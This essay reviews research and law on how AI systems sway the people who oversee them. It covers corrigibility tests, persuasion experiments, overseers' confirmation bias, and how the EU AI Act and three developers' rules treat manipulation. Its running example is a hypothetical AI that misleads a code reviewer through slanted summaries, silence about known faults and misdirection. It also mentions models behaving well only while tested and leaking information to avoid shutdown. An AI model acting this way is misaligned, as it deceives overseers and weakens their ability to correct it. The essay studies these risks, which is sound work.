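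In their conclusion, they write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a harder problem for oversight. If a reviewer can change the AI's standards at any time, the AI can try to influence the reviewer, and designers can prevent this only by settling a great deal in advance. That tends to make the AI answer to its original overseer, whereas Christiano wanted AI systems to answer to the current one.

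### Influence without a motive

Removing an AI's motive to influence people makes it safe only if the influence it still has does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues, in their work on path-specific objectives, call a state stable if influence without a motive does it little harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and face many competing influences. But they offer no way to prove that a given state is stable.

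One experiment tested path-specific objectives in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever topics they see and the recommender earns a point for each click. With users' tastes as the protected state, the objectives slowed the change in tastes with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed tastes somewhat. Accurate recommenders changed them faster, because they kept showing people the same topics. Another method moved each recommender to different users at every step, so that it gained less from tastes it had shaped. This slowed the change at first, but tastes had changed more by the end, because the method also made the recommendations more accurate.

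In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong says that techniques like these can at best turn an AI's manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". This would reduce the total shift in the overseer's opinions. If an AI moved a reviewer's opinion by one point in a random direction in each of 40 sessions, she would typically end up about 6 points from where she started, compared with 40 points if it always pushed the same way. But the recommenders' influence had a consistent direction, because each recommendation strengthened the taste it served, and recommendations that served the taste better strengthened it more. An AI that explains things well could likewise keep moving its overseer towards its own way of seeing them, without gaining anything by it.

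Christiano's test examines the AI's aim directly, by asking the AI what it is trying to achieve. He argued that a series of such questions would distinguish an AI that is behaving corrigibly from one that is building an elaborate web of lies, with no middle ground between them. He thought the test could serve as a definition of corrigibility even if people seldom ran it.

Dai's honest adviser with the skewed view of moral philosophy passes the test. Dai added that such an adviser could also mislead a user about facts or strategy. In the reviewer's case, an AI might sincerely overrate the danger of one coding style and explain its reasons so clearly that she starts rejecting sound code changes.

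Christiano did not claim to prevent this. He thought a hasty moral judgement risked error with or without AI. If an AI reasoned better about some subjects than others, he said, separate work should deal with that. Dai replied that he was asking only for an AI as competent in philosophy as in science or persuasion, not for an end to moral error. He also doubted that people could simply be cautious about changing their values while everything else advanced very fast.

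Dai seems right about the limits of the test. Questions about the AI's aims would expose a scheming adviser unless it lied well, but they would miss a sincere one with bad judgement, because it would answer them truthfully. Only someone who looked at what its users had come to believe would notice the mistake.

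## Measured influence of AI on the people who use or check it

Researchers can test whether an AI has changed what its users believe by randomly assigning many people to either a group that uses the AI or a control group that does something else. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the AI. The control group serves as the baseline because researchers cannot observe the same reviewer over the same week both with and without the AI.

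A null policy in a formula can do nothing, but people in a control group have to spend the session doing something. The activity researchers choose for them determines what counts as the AI's influence.

| What the AI's users are compared with | Closest baseline | What the measured influence includes |
|---|---|---|
| People who use no AI | No AI | Everything the AI does, including giving useful information |
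| People who read a fixed text | A rival source | Only what the AI adds to the text |
| People who chat with an AI about something else | An AI that is running but silent on the question | The AI's arguments, but not the effect of chatting |
| People who use a neutral assistant | A rival system | Only the difference between the two assistants |
| People who talk to a human adviser | A rival adviser, like the doctor across the street | The AI's advantage over that adviser |
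| Their own earlier answers | Starting state | Everything that happened in between, including second thoughts |

### One AI against several kinds of people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used several of these comparisons at once. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or a leading language model instructed to persuade by supplying information, and participants were not told which.

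The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. Rating the same position twice, or typing for 15 minutes, could shift someone's answer even without any argument. That would happen in the control group too, so subtracting its average removes the effect.

The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

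| AI compared with | AI's measured influence on agreement |
|---|---|
| Chat on an unrelated subject | About 13 points |
| Ordinary crowd workers | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 points |

The AI was about equally persuasive in every row, and the figures differ because some of its opponents were better than others. A company choosing between an AI adviser and a human one would look at the rows about people. The 13 points are more relevant to how far an AI could move the company's reviewer, because switching off the AI would not leave her arguing with a world champion instead.

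The AI usually wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

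This is worrying for oversight, since a long report full of claims might win approval even if several were wrong. However, the limits changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together, so the experiment does not establish that the claims themselves persuaded people. A reviewer can also check a claim against the code, which is hard to do during a 14-minute chat.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to the AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p, so Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio compares the increases rather than total donations. If people had given 40p after the neutral chat, they would have given about 61p after talking to the AI, or 1.3 times the roughly 47p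 given after talking to a canvasser.

### A control group that also hears arguments

A fixed text can be persuasive too. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which messages written by language models changed readers' attitudes, even on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons. An AI that is no more persuasive than a fixed text may therefore still have a good deal of influence.

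In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a policy, two investment funds or two health supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked to an AI that had a hidden instruction to favour one side. One version was also told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or fear, and the other was told not to deceive. The control group instead turned over cards with short written arguments, which also favoured one side.

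The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and ended up on the side that the cards or the AI favoured.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI with only a hidden goal won over similar shares of people on policy and health, 46% and 41%. It did better than the cards on policy and worse on health mainly because the cards' results varied more, from 31% on policy to 46% on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more appealing because they looked like reviews from a focus group, while the policy cards looked like summaries of search results.

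The same problem affects the study's main measure, the odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who changed sides divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the AI group's odds divided by the control group's. The AI with manipulative instructions won over more people on health than on policy, yet its odds ratio was lower on health (1.4) than on policy (2.1). A safety team could truthfully report that the AI without those instructions was no more persuasive than the control on health, even though four in ten of the people who had disagreed with that AI took its side after talking with it.

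Every group received arguments, so the experiments measure how much more a conversation changes people's minds than reading one-sided arguments does. They don't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. Participants' decisions also moved less than their stated views. On policy, 39% of those who talked to the AI with only a hidden goal agreed to sign a petition for its side, compared with 34% of those who read the cards.

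The instructions to manipulate had a surprisingly small effect on persuasion. On policy, they raised the share of the AI's replies that contained a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the AI won over only slightly more people. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to persuade less, while those that attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources tended to persuade more. These are only correlations, and the language model used to identify the techniques did badly in difficult cases. Still, they suggest that an AI could avoid most of a list of forbidden techniques and influence people nearly as much.

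### Summaries that nobody asked to persuade

The AI systems in these experiments were told to persuade people. An overseer's AI is usually told to inform her, but it can change her opinions too. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with accounts of the past. According to *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read summaries from GPT-4o or Wikipedia of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led American universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) presents the results as evidence that summaries can shift readers' social and political opinions even if nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade them.

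The baseline is Wikipedia's account, which presumably influences its readers too. The experiment compares the effects of the two accounts, so it does not show which one leaves people with the more accurate view.

This makes it hard to find a neutral assistant for a control group. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to decide whether to change US defence spending. Some talked to a neutral chatbot, and others to one of two chatbots that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The framing alone significantly changed people's budgets compared with the neutral chatbot. But this comparison treats the neutral chatbot's influence as zero, so it misses any slant that the chatbots share. If the neutral chatbot lowered support for spending by 5 points and a framed one lowered it by 8, the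 measured influence would be only 3 points.

When an overseer reads an AI's summary of test results, a better baseline for measuring the summary's influence is how she would have judged the results if she had read them directly. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a similar comparison, in which customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original review. The researchers attribute the difference to the summaries' more positive framing.

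Summaries can also drop the limits on a finding. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Most of the models made broader claims than the original papers even when asked to be accurate, and the odds of a sweeping generalisation were nearly five times as high in their summaries as in summaries by people. The study did not test how the summaries affected readers' beliefs. But if an AI turned "the tests passed on Linux" into "the tests passed", the company's reviewer could easily approve a change that fails on Windows.

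### People who check an AI's answers

Participants in these experiments had no particular reason to doubt what they read, but an overseer's job is to find out whether the AI is right. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers judged answers by GPT-4, a model from 2023, to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 chose the correct one 75% of the time.

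For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave final estimates. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

Participants roughly tripled the odds they gave to the correct answer, compared with their first estimates. The two groups did about equally well, with 73% of answers right for those who had the guidance and 74% for those who did not. But about 16 hours of research per person made participants no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, which would have got 75% right.

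When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident again after researching it. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The research did help them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right. The researchers attribute the rise on wrong answers to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but nobody in the experiment did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. On some of these questions, an amateur's research may tend to lead to the wrong conclusion even without the AI's influence.

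The guidance may even have done harm. In the first wave, participants who had it did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%), though the difference disappeared in the second wave. Participants were relying on GPT-4 to help them find its own mistakes, but for the questions it had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the lines of research it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

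Earlier results looked more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. A new analysis of those conversations in *Confirmation bias* found that, on factual questions, people who sent the model more messages were more often wrong, and those who sent none did best. The people who sent none may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy beats the model only while people can correctly answer some questions that it gets wrong.

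In a further experiment with 192 people and harder questions, participants who could chat with a model got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 older experiments, which likewise found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The choice of control also affects how promising a method of oversight looks. Researchers often compare AI debate with an adviser assigned to argue for the correct answer half the time. A judge who always trusts that adviser is right 50% of the time. If the adviser can instead choose which answer to defend and is right 75% of the time, a judge who always trusts it is also right 75% of the time. A debate that got judges to 70% would beat the first control but not the second. The researchers who ran the 106-person experiment knew of no published test in which a method of oversight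 beat the harder control with human judges and a leading model.

### Average effects and individual people

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied everyday advice from GPT-4o. Their 1,035 participants each chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the belief again. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden aim that served someone else's interests, such as making the user depend on it. In others it had an aim meant to help the user, or no hidden aim.

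*Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a news report on this research, gives a median shift of 3.3 points and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the shifts vary) of about 22. Shen and colleagues give the same standard deviation but describe the median as near 0. They also report an average shift of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, or about 3.3 points, so the news report may have mislabeled the mean as the median.

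In either case, the typical figure is a poor guide to what happened to any one person. Ignoring direction, the average shift was 15.7 points. Many people moved a long way, some up and some down, and most of this movement cancelled out in the average. But we can't attribute all of it to GPT-4o. The shifts are changes from each person's own earlier rating, and everyone talked to the AI, so some of the movement could come from people placing the slider a little differently the second time.

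A control group would remove that noise from the average, but it could not show what any one person would have believed otherwise. In the investment experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the cards persuaded 35 people in 100 and the AI with only a hidden goal persuaded 62. The choice between the cards and the AI mattered to at least 27 people in 100, if the AI would have persuaded all 35 of those the cards persuaded, and to up to 97 (35 + 62), if it would have persuaded none of them. The results fit both cases, and recruiting more participants would not help, because nobody both read the cards and talked to the AI from the same starting point. A court deciding whether an AI changed one person's decision would need to know what that person would have decided without the AI, which these results don't show.

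The reviewer's company could measure the AI's average influence on her by randomising code changes instead of people. The AI would report on a random half of the changes she sees, and the company would compare her approval rates for the two halves. This would be more useful to the company than the AI's average influence on strangers, but it would not show what she would have decided about last Tuesday's change to the login code without the AI's report. She may also become stricter on the changes without a report because of what she has learned from the reports, which would make the AI's influence look smaller than it is.

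Another possibility is to predict each person's response. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcript of each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for a prediction that nobody's rating would change. People for whom the models predicted larger changes generally did change more. But the simulated recommender that learned to avoid steering its users relied on predictions of how their tastes would change, and changes in real people seem much harder to predict.

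Automated detectors of manipulative language did worse. Of the existing measures Shen and colleagues tried, only an overall persuasiveness rating was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly. This agrees with Akbulut and colleagues' finding that a large increase in the number of manipulative replies persuaded hardly any more people.

### After the experiment ends

Most of the experiments measured influence within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's influence, compared with the neutral chat, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

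The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, but an overseer may read the same AI's reports every working day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it, and the other experiments did not test this either. Slow drift is also very hard to detect in a short experiment. If an AI moves people by one point per session, as in the earlier example of the reviewer, and people's shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points, researchers would need about 7,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one session's effect. If the shifts added up, the difference after 40 sessions would be 40 points, and a handful of people in each group could be enough. But the company would have to keep some of its reviewers away from the AI for all 40 sessions.

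The participants were also rarely professionals at the task. The evaluators who checked GPT-4 were freelancers researching unfamiliar subjects, and most of the others were people taking part in online studies. Expertise might protect overseers somewhat. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. That difference is modest, and the dermatologists who became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer were experts. A professional reviewer also has more to lose from a bad decision than a paid study participant, but may be more tired and have a deadline.

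Control groups without AI are becoming harder to find. Of the participants in Shen and colleagues' study, 72% already used AI frequently or daily. Assigning such people to a group without AI removes it for an hour, but they keep what they have already learned from it. The reviewer's company would have the same difficulty if it switched off the AI for half its reviewers after a year, because it would learn only what happens when experienced users lose the AI. Those reviewers might have forgotten how to find certain faults, or kept stricter standards they had picked up from its reports. They would also still talk to colleagues who used it and review code written by other AI systems.

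A company can keep a true no-AI group only if it sets one up before the AI arrives, and that group remains a baseline only while its members stay away from the AI's users. If reviewers throughout the industry rely on the same AI and it makes them all slightly more lenient, comparing them with each other will not reveal the change.

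## Counterfactual tests in law and in developers' rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques to make people take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The rule therefore depends partly on what a person would have decided without the AI's influence, which experiments cannot show for any one person. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

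Taken alone, the quoted words would rule out good advice. The reviewer approves 69 changes with the careful AI's help. She would not have approved any of them without it, yet 63 of those decisions are right.

### What else Article 5(1)(a) requires

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out conditions that must all hold at once. Someone has to sell, deploy or use the AI system, and four further things have to be true:

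- the AI uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique;
- the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, or aims to;
- she takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken;
- the result is significant harm to her or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The guidelines also contain worked cases, which show how little the counterfactual decides.

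| Case | Outcome | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations from a transparent algorithm that users can control | Allowed | This is persuasion, not a manipulative technique |
| A language course that uses subliminal techniques with the learner's informed consent | Allowed | The learner chose it knowingly |
| A chatbot that subliminally steers smokers towards quitting | Allowed | The discomfort is temporary and health improves |
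| Security training that tricks staff with fake phishing messages | Allowed | No significant harm |
| A well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise without rest or water | Prohibited | All the elements are present, even if the provider intended no harm |

All five systems can lead people to decisions they would not otherwise take.

The technique element protects an accurate report. The Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the ban also covering manipulative and deceptive techniques. No human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission, citing *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, says that an AI can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data.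 It also gives the example of an AI that learns to recognise when people are testing it and behaves well only until the test ends.

Some of the listed techniques involve no false statement. Misdirection, for example, means drawing a person's attention to some content so that they miss other content. An AI would probably be using misdirection if it put the worst fault on the last page because the reviewer would be tired by then.

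Impaired ability concerns the state in which a person decides, regardless of what she decides. For the Commission, an informed decision includes knowing the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI might affect one's behaviour. An accurate report helps the reviewer understand the options and their risks and benefits. To understand how the AI might affect her behaviour, she needs to know how often it misses faults. She also needs to know this to interpret the cases where it reports no faults.

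The harm element of Article 5(1)(a) allows some influence that many people would object to. The article probably permits the honest lesson on stricter testing because the lesson uses no forbidden technique. It probably also permits the covert conditioning by a faster screen, which uses a forbidden technique but does no significant harm. If the screen nudged her towards approving faulty software for hospital pumps, the article would probably prohibit it.

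When authorities assess harm, they can consider cumulative effects, duration and the number of people affected. A drift of one point a session could therefore eventually count as harm, although no single session would. But the Commission also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines in the Act.

### Otherwise than what?

The article does not specify what to compare a person's decision with, and the European Commission's guidelines use three alternatives. To explain manipulative techniques, the Commission compares what people did with what they would have done without the techniques. For deceptive chatbots, it uses what they would have done without the chatbot or its content. To distinguish manipulation from persuasion, it considers what people would have decided if they had been fully aware of the influences on them.

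The counterfactual tests in law and in developers' rules can give different answers. Suppose an AI summarises the test results for a sound change and leaves out two trivial failures to make the change look better. The reviewer approves it.

| Compared with | Her decision in that case | Did the AI change her decision? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Reject, because she is only 70% confident | Yes |
| The same AI with an honest summary | Approve, because the failures are trivial | No |
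| Knowing that the summary was slanted | Probably reject until she has checked the tests | Yes, at least for a while |

I think the comparison with an honest summary fits the article best, because the technique has to cause the decision. It also allows good advice, since an honest report contains no technique to remove. But someone must first identify the technique and decide what the honest version would have been. There are many honest summaries of the same tests, and some would have persuaded her more than others.

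### The average consumer

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to cause the average consumer to take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. The legal standard is a consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Authorities therefore don't have to ask what one particular person would have done, or prove that any consumer's behaviour changed.

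The average consumer is a legal standard, so courts judge the typical reaction for themselves and need not show that some percentage of people fell for the practice. In the *Compass Banca* case of 2024, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

The European Commission also applies the test under the AI Act. Authorities should ask whether a technique is likely to impair the average member of the group the AI affects. If the AI tailors its messages so closely that no average is meaningful, authorities may look at specific people instead. The harm and the changed decision need only be likely.

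This approach avoids an unobservable comparison, but its outcome depends on how careful an authority expects people to be. If the average code reviewer is assumed to be careful, she would check a rosy summary against the tests, so the summary is unlikely to mislead her. Real overseers can be much less careful, like the paid testers who mostly let a dangerous command through. An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions, as it did in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

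The directive protects only consumers, not reviewers at work, but it does not require significant harm. The AI Act protects anyone, including employees, but it does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Its ban therefore does not cover an AI that deceives its developer's own evaluators before release, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. These evaluators are among the overseers alignment researchers worry about most.

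### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. By early December 2026, no authority or court seems to have published a decision applying Article 5(1)(a).

Enforcement of the Act as a whole has only just begun. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when its AI Office and national authorities started. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they concerned safety and security, transparency and copyright, all under the separate duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen,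 Denmark's digital agency, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections of prohibited practices. Article 5 contains several bans, though, so these inspections may not have concerned manipulation.

In the closest court case, a consumer association sued because a medical practice's chatbot had wrongly presented its doctors as specialists in fields such as plastic and aesthetic surgery. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm applied the older kind of law, the German Unfair Competition Act. The court held the two doctors who run the company responsible for the chatbot's claims, whatever its training data, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) dates the case to 12 May 2026. The ruling was not final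 in June because the court had allowed an appeal.

Newer EU bans do not depend on a counterfactual about anyone's decision. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks this ban if such output is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the design and the safeguards are inadequate. An authority can largely check this by running the system and examining its safeguards. Lawmakers may also list forbidden methods. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports on a plan to ban ten manipulative designs outright. A list is easier to enforce but, as Armstrong pointed out, it will not include new methods of influence.

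### What three developers have written

AI companies also write their own rules. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts are voluntary. The companies revise these documents often, so it matters when each version was published.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The versions published in 2025 prohibit a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis. By default, the model should also not mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The rule on agendas restricts the model's aim, while the rule on withholding compares what the user believes with what she would believe if the model had shared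 the information.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude mainly restricts the methods Claude may use to influence people. Claude may change people's beliefs by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and must not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also tells Claude to suspect manipulation if it would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if it expects the person to be upset on finding out. This test compares the person with an informed version of themselves, much like the fully aware person in the Commission's guidelines.

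Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* concerns the size of the effect. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result. The word "additional" implies a comparison with a world that lacks the model's abilities. The company uses the threshold to decide when to take further precautions, not to govern what a model may write in any one report. The EU also requires providers of the most advanced models to address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

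### A flag, a silence and a slanted summary

None of these rules restricts influence in itself. The table applies them to cases where an AI accurately flags a problem, files an empty report on a change despite having found a fault in it, or leaves failed tests out of a summary to win approval.

| Rule | Accurate flag | Silence about a known fault | Slanted summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed | Prohibited only if it counts as deceptive and significant harm is likely | Prohibited only if significant harm is likely |
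| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Not allowed if meant to leave a false impression | Not allowed |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not covered | Matters only as evidence of a dangerous ability | Matters only as evidence of a dangerous ability |

Every rule also lets the AI write nothing when it has found nothing, although a report that it found nothing is the only kind that changes the reviewer's decisions.

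Silence about a known fault is hard to classify under the AI Act. The Commission describes deception as presenting false or misleading information, and an AI that files an empty report presents no information. But an authority could argue that the reviewer has learned to read silence as a good sign, so an AI that exploits this misleads her as effectively as it would with a false statement.

The rules differ most over minor harm. If the hidden fault only misplaces a button, the AI Act permits the slanted summary, while OpenAI and Anthropic still forbid it. They also differ over the screen that rewards stricter testing. Anthropic's rule forbids it because it bypasses the reviewer's reasoning and she would probably be annoyed to discover it. OpenAI's rule against an AI pursuing its own agenda applies less clearly if her company ordered the trick, because the agenda is then the company's.

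These rules are less likely to cover accidental slant than deliberate slant. An AI might shorten "the tests passed on Linux" to "the tests passed" without aiming to win approval. The two developers' rules may not cover this, because they mostly concern what the AI tries to do or deliberately withholds. The AI Act can apply without intent, but the European Commission is lenient towards incidental errors if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. It would be less lenient in sensitive fields such as health.

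The lax version of the AI is an even harder case. It misses more faults than the careful one, but it stays silent only when it has found nothing, so no single report breaks a rule about aims or means. An authority could look at the effect of all the reports together, but it would then have to argue that missing faults is a technique.

A written rule also has to affect what the model does. For *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude write about 18,000 example conversations and stories based on Anthropic's constitution, and used them to train small add-ons for other companies' models. In an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, the add-ons helped, but giving the model a summary of the constitution as instructions had no significant effect. In another test, where a model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid shutdown, the summary did better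 than general safety instructions. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may follow written instructions better. Still, adding a rule against slanted summaries to the instructions may not stop the AI at the reviewer's company from writing them.
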